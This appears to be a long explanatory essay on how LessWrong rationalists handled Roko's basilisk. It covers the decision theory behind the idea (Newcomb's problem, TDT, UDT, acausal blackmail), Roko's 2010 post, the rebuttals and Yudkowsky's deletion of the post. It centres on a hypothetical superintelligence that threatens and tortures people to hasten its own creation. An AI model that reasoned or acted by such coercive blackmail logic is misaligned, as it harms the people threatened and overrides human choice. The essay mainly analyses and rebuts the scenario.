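# How online rationalist communities have responded to speculative AI threat scenarios, from Roko's basilisk onward

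## Who were the online rationalists, and why did they discuss frightening AI scenarios?

Roko's basilisk is a thought experiment about a future artificial intelligence that punishes people who knew it might exist and did not help create it. A user called Roko posted it in July 2010 on LessWrong, a web forum for people interested in reasoning and, in many cases, in the long-term dangers of AI. The forum's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, deleted the post and banned the subject for about five years, and the ban helped make the idea famous. Roko's argument relied on a theory of choice that members had been debating for about a year, and on a view of future AI that many of them shared. The forum's members were part of what people now call the rationalist community, a network of readers and writers around the blogs Overcoming Bias, LessWrong and, later, Slate Star Codex.

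### From a mailing list to a forum

The online rationalists' interest in rationality grew out of an earlier interest in AI. SL4, a mailing list about superintelligent AI, threats to human survival and the use of technology to remake human beings, carried its first message in February 2000, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of the rationality community*. The name stands for "Shock Level Four", the top level on Yudkowsky's scale of imagined technologies. Foresight Institute's *Yudkowsky's Scale of Future Shock Levels* defines a reader's place on the scale as the highest level he or she could face with "calm acceptance".

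Yudkowsky's research organisation began that July as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It was concerned with superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human. Yudkowsky thought that a machine able to improve its own design might pass human ability very quickly, an event that he and others called the singularity or the intelligence explosion. In late 2008 he debated this at length with the economist Robin Hanson, who doubted it. MIRI later published the exchange as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). If Yudkowsky was right, a machine with badly chosen goals would be an existential risk, one that could end humanity or permanently wreck its future.

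Choosing an AI's goals well is hard because people cannot write down everything they care about. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposed an early answer, known as CEV. An AI following CEV would predict what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster" (quoted in LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*), rather than follow their stated instructions. It would repeat the prediction for humanity as a whole and act on the wishes that converge. CEV was the community's sketch of a good superintelligence, and Roko would cast this AI, rather than a hostile one, as the punisher.

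On the SL4 mailing list, Yudkowsky was often exasperated by how other people reasoned. According to LessWrong's *History of Less Wrong*, he tried and failed to teach the list Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, and then withdrew into research. He later decided to teach rationality itself, hoping that some of his pupils would become AI safety researchers. From November 2006 he wrote essays for Overcoming Bias, a group blog whose other main author was Hanson. Those essays, known as "the Sequences", were LessWrong's initial content when it opened in February 2009.

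The new forum began with a mild, temporary topic ban. Yudkowsky said publicly that he felt AI had crowded out rationality on the old blog, so he banned discussion of the singularity and human-level AI until the end of April 2009. Members called these "The Topics that Must Not be Named", and LessWrong Wiki's *Topic that must not be named* records that SIAI became "The Institute that Must Not be Named".

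### How the forum worked

LessWrong ran on code from Reddit, and readers did most of the ranking by voting posts and comments up or down. These votes determined each user's score, called "karma". Anyone with 20 points could publish a post. According to LessWrong's original About page, a vote on a main post changed its writer's karma by ten points and a vote on a comment by one, and the software collapsed any comment that fell to −3. Editors picked posts for the front page. Moderators could remove off-topic posts and delete comments by people who persisted despite being voted down.

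In *Less Wrong: Progress Report*, written soon after the site opened to contributors on 5 March 2009, Yudkowsky counted 12,428 comments on 113 articles. In the replies, a user called Marshall complained of "runaway conformity", and said that Yudkowsky had told him he was not "ready" to comment and had asked others to vote him down. Another user thought the votes depended more on quality than opinion, with well-argued dissent doing well and only badly argued dissent being voted down "viciously". Both could be right, and a newcomer who disagrees and has not yet learned the house style will find it hard to tell whether people are voting down his opinion or the way he argued it.

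LessWrong's formal sponsor was the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, founded by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, but in practice Yudkowsky controlled the forum. The cryptographer Wei Dai called it "effectively 'owned' by" him in *everything-list and the Singularity*, a message recommending the site to an older mailing list. Yudkowsky had founded LessWrong, written its core texts and invented some of the theories debated there, and he could delete content. He also earned his living at an institute devoted to one of the forum's most contentious subjects. As a moderator, he could act on his own judgement as a researcher without review by a separate body.

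The best figures on the members come from later surveys, whose respondents chose to take part. In 2023, 75% of 558 respondents were cisgender men and 10% were women. Most were between 25 and 35, almost half lived in the United States, and 67% called themselves atheists. They tended to have degrees and to work in computing, engineering or a nearby field. A larger survey in 2016 included readers who had moved to other blogs. Of its respondents, 54% had read LessWrong without ever registering an account, and only 3.5% had published a post in its main section. About a quarter had found the site through *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, Yudkowsky's fan fiction. While 31% wanted a successor site to give AI less attention, 13% wanted it to give AI more. If the proportions were similar in 2010, the people whose comments survive from that year were a small and unusually committed part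 of the readership.

Activity on LessWrong peaked between 2011 and 2013, then fell as the main writers left for their own blogs. A new team rebuilt the site in late 2017, and activity recovered, according to the EA Forum, the discussion site of the related effective altruism movement. LessWrong is still busy in 2026. Lightcone Infrastructure, a Berkeley non-profit, runs both LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, a companion site for technical research.

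### Why strange arguments got a hearing

Much of the Sequences taught readers to distrust gut feeling. If human intuition goes wrong in predictable ways, then the oddness of a conclusion is weak evidence against it, and the honest course is to find the faulty step in the argument or accept the result. "The Least Convenient Possible World" was one of the early posts that Yudkowsky singled out for praise. Scott Alexander, who later started Slate Star Codex, wrote it under the pen name Yvain. It asked readers to face painful hypotheticals in the version that leaves no easy way out.

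As a result, the rationalists routinely discussed extreme cases. Over three days in September 2009, Yudkowsky published "Outlawing Anthropics", a puzzle about how to reason when there may be many copies of oneself, and "The Lifespan Dilemma", about a series of trades that each make a life enormously longer but slightly reduce the chance of living it. A list of that month's LessWrong posts shows 210 comments on one and 220 on the other. The audience was partly self-selected. Dai's older mailing list was devoted to the idea that all possible worlds are real, and he told its members of "a very strong correlation" between a taste for such ideas and an interest in the singularity.

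The same training could have helped members discount lurid scenarios, had they chosen to apply it. At SIAI's 2009 conference in New York, Yudkowsky gave a talk on biases and giant risks that dwelt on the conjunction fallacy, in which people find a story more plausible as it gains detail, though every added detail makes it less probable. The New Atlantis (2009) covered the event, and its reporter thought the example "ridiculous", on the ground that plausible does not mean probable. But the lesson applies fairly well to stories about future AI, because a scenario that needs a particular machine with particular motives and a particular view of the past becomes less probable with each requirement.

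### Choosing against a copy of oneself

Decision theory was a favourite subject of the rationalists, and Yudkowsky considered it important to his work on AI. He thought that people who built a powerful AI without understanding how a rational agent should choose would be unable to foresee its behaviour. *Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky, 2010) begins with the classic puzzle, Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969.

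A being called the Predictor sets out two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1 million or nothing. A player may take both boxes or only box B. The Predictor has already guessed the player's choice. If it expected the player to take only box B, it put $1 million inside; otherwise, it left the box empty. It has played a thousand such games and has never been wrong.

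Causal decision theory, the standard academic view, evaluates an action only by what it can physically bring about. The choice cannot change whether the million is already in the box, so taking both boxes yields $1,000 more either way ($1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000, or $1,000 instead of nothing). Yet people who reason this way go home with $1,000, while people who take one box go home with $1,000,000. The Predictor does not have to be perfect for this to hold on average. If it is right with probability *p*, one-boxers average $1,000,000 × *p* and two-boxers average $1,000 + $1,000,000 × (1 − *p*), so one-boxers do better when *p* exceeds 0.5005. In a passage that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson quotes in *Dude, it's like you read my mind*, Nozick found that people "divide almost evenly" over the answer and that each half tends to think the other is being silly.

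Suppose that before the Predictor looks, the player can make an unbreakable resolution to take only box B. Both camps agree that the player should make it, because the resolution causes the Predictor to put in the million. This is called precommitment, which means binding oneself in advance to carry out a promise or a threat even when doing so is no longer in one's interest.

The prisoner's dilemma raises the same difficulty with two players. Each chooses to cooperate or to defect, with these payoffs in dollars, the first player's first:

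| | Second cooperates | Second defects |
|---|---|---|
| **First cooperates** | 10, 10 | 0, 15 |
| **First defects** | 15, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting pays more whatever the other player does ($15 rather than $10 if the other cooperates, $1 rather than $0 if the other defects), so two causal reasoners both defect and get $1 each. If the second player is an exact copy of the first, both will make the same move and get either $10 each or $1 each, so cooperating is clearly better. A causal reasoner still defects, because it assumes that its own choice cannot affect the copy's move.

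Yudkowsky's alternative was timeless decision theory (TDT). A summary, *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, had been on the forum since August 2009, and members were discussing the full paper by September 2010. The summary's one-sentence version of the theory begins, "Choose as though controlling the logical output of the abstract computation you implement". That includes the output of every copy and simulation of the computation. Yudkowsky illustrated this with two calculators, one on Mars and one on Venus, both working out 123 × 456. Someone who sees 56,088 on the Martian display knows at once what the Venusian one shows, though no signal has passed between them. A TDT agent treats its decision as the answer to a calculation being done in several places. In Newcomb's problem, one of those places is the Predictor's model of the player, so the agent takes one box and gets the million.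 It also cooperates when it plays against its copy.

### Trade and blackmail without contact

This reasoning doesn't require the two players to meet, or even to live at the same time. In what is called acausal trade, each player predicts the other accurately enough to do what the other wants, because it foresees that the other will do the same. The same reasoning seems to allow acausal blackmail, a threat that works only because the victim predicts it, with no message or physical influence from the blackmailer.

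Alignment Forum's article on the basilisk explains the idea with two agents, Alice and Bob. Bob does not exist yet, but Alice is certain that he will, and she knows his program exactly. Bob will do things Alice likes if she has left him a large sum of money, and things she dislikes if she has not. If Bob reasons causally, Alice can ignore him. By the time he exists, she has already either paid or not, so punishing her would only leave him worse off, and she can see from his program that he won't do it. If Bob follows TDT, he can treat Alice's mental model of him as another instance of himself. His decision is then also the one she predicted, so a firm policy of punishing her for not paying might have led her to pay. The same reasoning that lets a TDT agent keep a promise when it is no longer convenient also lets it carry out a threat.

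This is still far from a working threat. Alice needs near-perfect knowledge of Bob, and no one has shown formally that a TDT agent would give in. No one has a reason to blackmail an agent known to refuse all blackmail.

Members had come close to the idea before Roko wrote. Under the August 2009 summary, a commenter described a contest in which a person sends a program to play the prisoner's dilemma against TDT programs. Sending a causal program earned 6, because it exploited the TDT programs' willingness to cooperate, while sending another TDT program earned 5. Yudkowsky asked what would happen if the TDT programs resolved to defect against any causal program, so that people would have a reason not to send one. That would be a threat from machines meant to change what their makers do beforehand. He listed the question of who commits first among the theory's open problems, and said that such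 questions led quickly into "very dangerous territory", like throwing the steering wheel out of the window in a game of chicken.

His remark treats an idea as something to be careful with, and the community had terms for such ideas. An information hazard is a risk of harm from the spread of information, even true information. Instructions for building a weapon are an obvious example, and Bostrom has sorted others into types. A "basilisk", named after a legendary reptile that kills with a glance, is a narrower kind: information that harms the person who takes it in. David Langford gave the word its modern sense in "BLIT", a 1988 science fiction story about an image that destroys the mind of anyone who sees it. Unlike Langford's image, a basilisk based on acausal blackmail would work only on a reader who followed the argument, because such a threat can reach only someone able to predict the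 blackmailer.

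## What did Roko's post argue, and how did its first readers answer it?

LessWrong members were already discussing blackmail by an AI when Roko took up the subject. In February 2010, Stuart Armstrong had written about an AI that tells its keeper he might be a simulation. In March he described acausal blackmail as a consequence of TDT, following a talk by Yudkowsky at an SIAI workshop. RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk*, an article on a sceptics' wiki often critical of LessWrong, gives this history and describes Roko as a prolific and well-respected member who was an SIAI intern at the time. Yudkowsky soon deleted Roko's post, but copies of it and its comments survive on other sites.

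### What Roko wrote

On 22 July 2010 Roko published "Public Choice and the Altruist's Burden", about people who thought SIAI's work mattered more than anything else and felt guilty about neglecting their families for it. The next day he proposed a solution in "Solutions to the Altruist's burden: the Quantum Billionaire Trick". The threat that made him famous was one part of this post, which also covered gambling across parallel universes and trading with hostile AIs that might exist in some of them.

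The argument starts from a superintelligence that has turned out well. An AI following CEV would care about human lives, and since about 150,000 people die every day, each day's delay in its arrival would mean deaths it could have prevented. It would therefore prefer to have existed sooner, and how soon it exists depends on how much money and work people contribute beforehand. It can't ask for their help before it exists, but some of them can think about what it will do, and they may give more if they expect it to punish people who held back. So, Roko wrote, the AI "may have precommitted to punish all potential donors" who knew about existential risks and gave less than their whole disposable income.

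A threat can't influence people who have never heard of existential risk, so the AI would have no reason to punish them. The most likely targets would be people who had thought of this argument, because they had the best chance of working out how the AI would reason. Roko imagined a future of "fun and plenty" for people who had ignored the problem and a "living hell" for perhaps the less generous half of those who had tried to help. Giving more out of fear might not save them, since he thought the AI would be even more inclined to punish donors who reasoned that way. He called this unjust, but "the kind of unjust thing that is oh-so-very utilitarian". Utilitarianism judges acts by their effect on total well-being, so it can permit cruelty to a few people if that saves enough others.

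The argument also requires the threat to change what people do. Roko expected readers to doubt this, and replied that one person at SIAI was already severely worried by the idea. The AI must also be able to reach its victims, who may have died long before it was built. According to RationalWiki, it would simulate them, which frightens people who share Yudkowsky's view that an exact copy of a person is that person. RationalWiki says the whole premise becomes meaningless without that view. This is slightly overstated, because the AI could punish donors who were still alive without copying them, and some people would pay to spare even a stranger from torture.

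Roko proposed escaping the AI's threat by buying a lottery ticket. On the "many worlds" interpretation of quantum mechanics, which Yudkowsky favoured, everything that can happen does happen in some branch of reality, so anyone who buys a ticket wins in at least one branch. Roko thought a donor who had firmly resolved to give all the winnings to AI research would have kept his side of the bargain for the price of the ticket. When a commenter asked whether Roko was really doing this, he answered "sure". It would be odd for the AI to accept this bargain, because an ordinary lottery pays out less than it takes in, so across all the branches AI research would get more money if the donor gave it the price of the ticket directly.

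### An argument against building the AI

Roko was attacking SIAI's plan, although many later retellings presented the basilisk as an appeal for donations. In *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk*, the LessWrong contributor Rob Bensinger (2015) quotes an exchange from the original comments that shows this. A commenter called Gerard objected that threats of torture would produce "a bloodthirsty pitchfork-wielding mob storming the gates of SIAI" and no extra money. Roko replied, "Right, and I am on the side of the mob with pitchforks." He wanted SIAI to replace CEV with a goal that could not lead an AI to use "negative incentives" on people working to reduce existential risk. He still favoured building a superintelligence, provided it had different goals.

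Bensinger attributes the confusion about Roko's post to a claim that can lead to two different conclusions. Roko claimed that if people build an AI based on coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), it will punish its half-hearted supporters. Someone who accepts that claim can decide to support the project fully or, as Roko did, conclude that nobody should build such an AI.

Yudkowsky's position was closer to this than his angry reply suggested. He later wrote that if he had expected a particular design to torture people who had not helped, "I would just build a different AI instead". He disagreed with Roko about what CEV would do. He thought it obvious that no AI following CEV would behave this way, because torture and blackmail go against the human values it would be carrying out. In the comments under Bensinger's post, a critic answered with one of Yudkowsky's slogans, "Shut up and multiply".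 Yudkowsky had argued that it would be right to torture one person for fifty years if this kept specks of dust out of enough other people's eyes. Bensinger replied that accepting this way of adding up harms does not mean a real AI would find torture the best way to prevent them. CEV would behave as Roko feared only if a wiser humanity chose to torture the people who had tried to save it, and Roko did not show that it would.

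Bensinger also thought Roko could have left out blackmail and argued only that utilitarians will commit atrocities for the greater good, that CEV is utilitarian, and that CEV is therefore dangerous. The critic disagreed, saying that the danger came from combining utilitarian goals with a decision theory that takes one box in Newcomb's problem. The critic was right about this, because an AI that reasons causally would gain nothing by punishing people for the past, however utilitarian its goals.

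If Roko's argument was right, his post endangered its readers, because people who had never heard of the argument were safe. One commenter defended him, arguing that somebody else would eventually have thought of the idea, so an early warning gave people more time to change the AI's design.

### Why carry out the threat?

Most members who replied rejected the argument, according to LessWrong's article on the basilisk. RationalWiki, which has no reason to favor the forum, also reports "extensive refutation" in the original comments, but adds that some commenters complained that reading the post had put them at greater risk.

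The usual objection was that the AI would gain nothing by punishing anyone. Suppose that a person's help is worth 100 units to the AI and that punishing someone costs it 10. The AI's payoffs, once the person has thought of the threat, are:

| | Person helps | Person refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **AI punishes refusal** | 100 | −10 |
| **AI never punishes** | 100 | 0 |

An AI that reasons causally is in the same position as Bob when he reasons causally. It would only lose 10 by punishing, so anyone who knows how it reasons can ignore the threat.

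Roko, however, had assumed an AI that reasons differently. In a 2014 Reddit thread, Yudkowsky called the AI's lack of incentive to follow through on its threat the "most blatant obstacle" to the basilisk, but admitted that it was not decisive. The objection is doubtful under most theories that let rational agents cooperate in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. If people's fear of punishment depended on the AI's choice, as the Predictor's guess depends on the player's choice in Newcomb's problem, a TDT agent might punish for the same reason that it takes one box.

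Yudkowsky therefore also objected that a bluff would serve the AI better than a real threat. The best outcome for the AI would be for people to believe the threat and help, and for it then to avoid using resources to punish those who did not. The critic under Bensinger's post replied that an AI that bluffs is behaving like someone who takes both boxes, while Roko's argument assumes an AI that takes only one box. Bensinger answered that a TDT agent takes one box because it can't fool the Predictor. If it could, it would let the Predictor put in the million and then take both boxes. People are far easier to fool than the Predictor, so the AI could get their help without carrying out any punishment.

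Another commenter thought this was contradictory, because people could not be sure that a superintelligence's threat was empty if it was clever enough to fool them. Bensinger replied that it could fool people only once it existed. Until then, they would have only their own rough idea of it, which has no superhuman powers of persuasion.

### Who knows enough to be blackmailed?

The case for bluffing depends on how little people know about the AI. In his first comment under the post, Yudkowsky doubted that anyone foolish enough to think about distant blackmailers knew enough about them to be in danger, and was not sure that he did himself. By 2014 he was more definite, writing that nobody on Earth had the knowledge needed to be blackmailed in this way, even if they tried.

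The numbers in the table show why such knowledge matters. Suppose a person has a 20% chance of helping, whether or not the AI will really punish refusal. Punishing then has an expected value of 0.2 × 100 − 0.8 × 10 = 12 for the AI, while never punishing has an expected value of 20. Punishing becomes worthwhile only if people can tell a real threat from an empty one and help more often when it is real. In this example, a real threat would have to raise the chance of help from 20% to just over 27%.

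Alice could tell the difference because she had Bob's program. In 2010 nobody had a superintelligence's program, or even a complete version of the theory it was supposed to follow. Yudkowsky's paper on TDT left the formal statement of the theory for later, and RationalWiki concludes that "the theory does not yet exist". RationalWiki also compares a person modelling a superintelligence to an ant modelling a human, and suggests that people who try end up frightening themselves with a story made from their own fears.

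This seems to be the best of the rebuttals, but it is weaker if the AI loses little by punishing people. If it lost only 0.1 units per person punished, a real threat would need to raise the chance of help only from 20% to about 20.08%. A superintelligence with vast resources might well lose that little, and then even a faint link between what people expect and what the AI does would be enough. But it is hard to see where that link would come from while people have no AI to examine and no finished theory of how it would choose. They may know more one day, and Yudkowsky worried that someone might then repair Roko's argument. He said he was withholding other objections in case his published ones failed.

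### Refusing on principle

Yudkowsky also said in his first comment that the general answer to blackmail was to accept all mutually beneficial acausal trades and "ignore all attempts at acausal blackmail". This removes the AI's reason to make a threat. If *p* is the chance that a person gives in, the AI's expected gain from a real threat is 100 × *p* − 10 × (1 − *p*), which is positive only when *p* is greater than 1 in 11, or about 9%. If the AI knows that a person will never give in, *p* is zero and it can expect to lose 10 by making the threat.

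Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai developed after TDT, gives this answer a more general basis. A UDT agent chooses the best policy for all the situations it might meet, rather than the best action in the situation at hand. Giving in may be the least harmful response to a particular threat, but an agent with a policy of giving in will attract more threats. If an agent has a policy of refusing, an AI that could simulate it accurately would discover this and leave it alone.

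The margin for error may be small, though. The AI gains on average from the threat whenever *p* exceeds the loss from punishing divided by the sum of that loss and the value of help. If the loss is 0.1 and help is still worth 100, the threshold is about 1 in 1,000. An AI that couldn't tell people apart might then threaten everyone because one person in 500 would give in, and people who firmly refused would be punished too. RationalWiki tries to exclude this case by saying that a simulation too poor to reveal a person's refusal is too poor to count as that person. But a copy might get one decision wrong and still be similar enough to the original person that they would care what happens to it.

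The critic who commented on Bensinger's post raised two more objections. People can't reliably bind themselves in advance, and if both sides could, whoever committed first would win. Alice might resolve to ignore Bob's threats, but if she foresees that Bob will punish her anyway, she has a reason not to make that resolution. Living earlier doesn't help her, because she is reacting to what she expects him to do. Bensinger replied that people sometimes give in to ordinary blackmail and sometimes resist it. To make acausal blackmail a serious worry, Roko had to show that rationality requires people to give in or that they can't help doing so, and he had shown neither. This is a fair reply to Roko, but it leaves open the question of who commits first, which Yudkowsky had already listed among TDT's unsolved problems in 2009.

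Bensinger added that rational agents have good reason to punish attempted blackmail, to discourage others from trying it. An AI's threats might therefore make people less likely to build it. Gerard had made a similar point about the mob.

Yudkowsky later proposed a way to deal with agents that race to commit first. He was writing about such races in general, not about Roko, and used a version of the ultimatum game. Yudkowsky and another player have $10 to divide, and he considers $5 each fair. The other player demands $6 and has committed to leaving both with nothing if Yudkowsky refuses. Yudkowsky would accept with a probability slightly below 5/6. The other player then expects slightly less than $6 × 5/6 = $5, so demanding more than a fair share gains nothing. For a demand of $8, the probability would be just below 5/8. Committing earlier makes no difference, because the response depends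 only on the size of the demand.

Against a demand for $6, a player who follows the rule averages about $3.33 a game, 67 cents less than the $4 he would keep by always accepting. He gives up that money to remove the other side's reason to be greedy. The rule also assumes that both players have the same idea of a fair share. If each sincerely believes that $6 is fair for himself, they will sometimes both end up with nothing. When the rule is applied to blackmail, where the blackmailer's fair share is presumably zero, it still lets the victim give in occasionally. In the example with a punishment cost of 10, he can do so less than once in every eleven threats.

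### Rival AIs and enormous stakes

Other replies argued that Roko's scenario was unlikely. RationalWiki lists about ten things that must all be true for the threat to work, including that this particular AI will exist, that it can copy people who are long dead and that it has no better use for its resources. If there were ten independent conditions, each with a 50% chance of being true, the chance of all ten being true would be less than one in a thousand. The science fiction writer Charles Stross argued in 2013 that if a superintelligence emerges through many rounds of self-improvement, people living now are only its remote ancestors. Blaming them for its late arrival, he said, would be like blaming Hitler's great-great-grandmother for Hitler.

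When a commenter thought that even one in a billion was too high a probability for Roko's AI, Roko asked "Why so small?" and added that 10<sup>50</sup> future lives were at stake. One billionth of 10<sup>50</sup> is still 10<sup>41</sup>, so someone who multiplies the probability by the number of lives would not dismiss the AI just because it is very improbable.

In the same discussion, Yudkowsky made an objection that deals with this better. He said it is just as reasonable to imagine an opposing AI that punishes everyone who helped Roko's. If the two are equally likely and equally cruel, giving money reduces one danger exactly as much as it increases the other, however many lives are at stake. Roko accepted a version of this objection in 2020, when he compared his argument to Pascal's wager. But a believer could say that the AI people are trying to build is more likely than its opposite,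 and when the stakes are 10<sup>50</sup> lives, even a tiny difference in probability brings the problem back. To avoid it, people have to stop letting enormous imagined stakes outweigh any degree of doubt.

A later commenter under Bensinger's post argued that rival AIs could compete for people's help by offering better terms. An AI that offers rewards as well as punishments should attract more help than Roko's. Another could offer the same terms in return for one cent, and a third could drop the punishments, since most people would rather support an AI that tortures nobody. Someone else pointed out that all of these AIs could be lying.

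### What nobody had proved

Yudkowsky admitted in his first comment that he could not prove that refusing blackmail was the right policy, and said a proof would have to wait for a better version of TDT. LessWrong's article describes much the same position years later: UDT is not fully formalised and nobody has formally defined an equilibrium free of blackmail, but nobody has shown that a theory such as TDT or UDT would give in to blackmail. Editors last changed the article's wording in November 2022, according to Alignment Forum's revision history, so it does not cover later work.

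A proof would need an exact way to tell a threat from an offer. "I will help you only if you pay" and "I will hurt you unless you pay" both make how someone is treated depend on what they do. People tell them apart by asking what would have happened if the two parties had never dealt with each other. That is easy to answer for a shopkeeper or a mugger, but much harder for an AI that does not exist yet and whose existence depends on whether people help it.

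LessWrong's article says that if TDT or UDT were open to blackmail, this would suggest a fault in the theory. One commenter under Bensinger's post went further and said that any philosophy that led to the basilisk should be rejected, even if nobody could find the mistake in it. Another member objected that many important ideas sound implausible at first, and that anyone who takes these decision theories seriously needs an answer to the cases they produce. RationalWiki tells worried readers that they are not obliged to follow any decision theory and can drop one that gives terrible results.

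## Why was the post deleted, and how did members take the ban?

In April 2009, fifteen months before he deleted Roko's post, Yudkowsky argued in the LessWrong essay *Well-Kept Gardens Die By Pacifism* that good online communities die mainly because they refuse to defend themselves. In his account, a fool joins, and members who feel obliged to correct his mistakes let him take over the conversation. Then a second fool joins and the two start talking to each other. The members with the highest standards leave first because they have the best places to go. Moderators could prevent this by deleting posts and banning people, but they hesitate because it feels like censorship. Yudkowsky thought academics were especially naive about this because universities exclude most people before anyone has to silence them.

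He had once put the hesitation down to naivety. By 2009 he suspected it came from an egalitarian instinct to stop any chieftain from growing too powerful, which makes members distrust anyone who can ban them. He usually supported moderators, even ones who opposed him in a forum's internal politics. He wrote that a community whose moderators really were abusive "is probably not worth saving", and that a member who disliked the person in charge could always leave, as he had once done.

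Yudkowsky left most of the moderation on LessWrong to voters. He urged members to vote down comments that seemed poor, even if they worried about groupthink, and bet that they would be right nine times out of ten. The essay does not discuss dangerous ideas, and Roko, a respected member who wrote a dense technical post, bore little resemblance to the fool in its story. But Yudkowsky had made clear that he thought a moderator should act early and on his own judgement, without waiting until nobody could question the decision.

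### The reply to Roko

Yudkowsky began his comment under Roko's post by calling him an idiot. He then told readers, in capitals, not to think in detail about superintelligences that might want to blackmail them, because only such thinking could give the AI a motive to carry out its threat. He said he was banning the post because it might give people "horrible nightmares", as Roko said the idea had already done to someone at SIAI, and because it might give distant superintelligences a motive to follow through against anyone foolish enough to think about them carefully.

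Yudkowsky was dismayed that someone clever enough to have "a genuinely dangerous thought" was not clever enough to keep quiet about it. He explained that he had used capitals because Roko had done something that might give superintelligences more reason to do "extremely evil things". He then deleted the post and the discussion under it. A member who later found a cached copy noticed that the angry comment had gained at least three points, so some readers evidently approved. Yudkowsky did not ban Roko, but Roko soon removed everything else he had written on the site.

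### The explanation of 2014

In August 2014 Yudkowsky gave a longer account on Reddit. He said he had "very foolishly yelled" at Roko out of shock, because Roko believed he had found an idea that would cause future AIs to torture anyone who had thought of it, and had promptly posted it on the public internet.

Yudkowsky said the thought that Roko's claim about CEV might be correct "never occurred to me for a fraction of a second". He had skipped over that claim and considered the whole family of similar scenarios, and he feared that some unknown variant might survive the obvious objections. He argued that reading about these scenarios could not benefit anyone, so the decent thing was to take the post down, however probable the danger was. He compared this to Langford's story, in which the villains paint the deadly image on walls and the good people try to clean it off. He thought his mistake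 was leaving out the disclaimers that would have shown he was not agreeing with Roko.

His July 2010 comment supports much of this. It describes the blackmailers as "distant" superintelligences of no particular design, and the friendly AI that SIAI hoped to build as a protector that would make any worthwhile trades on people's behalf and cancel out the effects of real blackmail. So he seems to have set Roko's claim about CEV aside at once. He also rejected the argument well before 2014. In a December 2010 comment under *Best career models for doing research?*, he wrote that Roko's post "was, in fact, wrong" and that correctly programmed friendly AIs should not be a threat.

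Other parts of the two accounts are harder to reconcile. In 2014 he said he had not decided that the idea was probably a real hazard. In July 2010 he had called it genuinely dangerous, without mentioning variants, and had written as if posting it might already have made things worse. He was more explicit in the comments on *How To Lose 100 Karma In 6 Hours*, a December 2010 post by the user waitingforgodel. When someone asked whether he regretted knowing about the basilisk, he replied that his job would one day require him to be one of two or three people who checked whether the affair had done any damage and tried to repair it. He added that he had noticed this class of ideas in about 2004 or 2005 and had assumed that nobody clever enough to see it would be stupid enough to talk about it. He sounds much more worried here than in the Reddit account, though he could hold such a view without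 believing Roko's version.

His remarks about readers' distress are also hard to reconcile. In July 2010, the first reason he gave for deleting Roko's post was that it had given readers nightmares. Under waitingforgodel's post, he warned that the idea had severely tormented people with obsessive-compulsive tendencies and compared it to a video that triggers epileptic fits. But he added that when he deleted Roko's post, he had not realised it could immediately harm unusually vulnerable readers. Perhaps he considered nightmares a milder problem and heard about the serious cases later.

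A critic commenting on *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* took the July comment as proof that Yudkowsky had been "genuinely scared". Bensinger replied that Yudkowsky had acted because of the nightmares, the fear that a variant might work, and outrage. These reasons are compatible, and Yudkowsky may not have separated them before deleting the post. Another commenter suspected a publicity stunt, since a clever person trying to hide something would not draw attention to it. Bensinger thought anger and haste explained it better, and someone else pointed out that the site carried no advertisements and that the publicity was bad.

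### The first objections

Members used the same language of probabilities as Roko to argue about the deletion. One defended it, arguing that if a post raised the chance of an AI going wrong by even a trillionth of a percent, it was almost certainly not worth keeping. Another replied that nobody could estimate such an effect well enough to know whether it was positive or negative, and that deleting posts for such reasons made the community look like "paranoid nutjobs", which might itself make a bad outcome more likely. A third asked what would stop people who reasoned like this from killing a million others if their estimates seemed to justify it. He added that he had a backup of every deleted comment.

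One defender of the ban argued that if Roko's post was false, it did not deserve protection, and if it was true, no informed person would want to read it. But readers usually find out whether an argument is false by discussing it. Denying protection to false posts would also justify deleting any post that contained a mistake, and a forum about reasoning needs to allow such posts.

Someone else begged newcomers not to investigate, warning that their curiosity was affecting their judgement. He ended with a line in ROT13, a cipher that replaces each letter with the one thirteen places along in the alphabet. In it he again told them to stop looking and added, "Curiosity resistance fail."

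### December 2010

The quarrel was worst that December, in the thread about research careers. A member in Finland had asked whether part-time journalism might leave him more time for research than a university job would. Roko joined the discussion, which drifted to his deleted post, and comments began to disappear.

The software did not notify members when a moderator removed their comments. One member who had mentioned Roko's post knew he might be going too far, so he had asked the moderators to let him edit his comment instead of deleting it. Nobody replied, which puzzled him until he checked and found that the comment was gone. Another member called this creepy, writing, "Even the people being censored don't know it." Others thought the software was designed this way to keep trolls from noticing that nobody could see their comments, or that the behavior was unintended.

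Members also disagreed about how far to trust Yudkowsky. One said he believed Yudkowsky was honest and much cleverer than himself, but did not want to rely on his judgement until people had discussed the matter thoroughly. A defender replied that a reader who understood why the idea was dangerous would already have been exposed to it. The defender also thought members were making far too much of Yudkowsky's possible mistakes, since only one post had been banned in the site's history. When Yudkowsky wrote that Roko had been wrong, somebody asked how he could know, saying that he had either worked out much more decision theory than he had published or was refusing to call any theory correct if it led to Roko's conclusion.

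By then Roko had come to favor secrecy. In a comment that is evidently his, he wrote that he regretted the five years he had spent learning about such things, and that the people who kept this knowledge to themselves were right to think releasing it would do more harm than good.

The most candid account from SIAI's side came from a commenter who was apparently Carl Shulman, a researcher close to the institute. Answering a list of questions from waitingforgodel, he said that Roko's post was a garbled version of work he had been doing at the Future of Humanity Institute. He believed Yudkowsky had wanted to protect readers and had accepted that SIAI would look bad. He also thought the information was probably harmful on balance to most readers, because of a small chance of something very bad, though he called this estimate unstable. Nevertheless, he wrote, "clearly it was a mistake to delete".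 The deletion had frightened people and sent more of them looking for the post than would otherwise have read it, so if he was right about the harm, the ban had increased it.

He added that Yudkowsky agreed it was a mistake. Another member qualified this, saying that, as he understood it, Yudkowsky wished he had quietly persuaded Roko to take the post down but still thought removing it was better than leaving it up.

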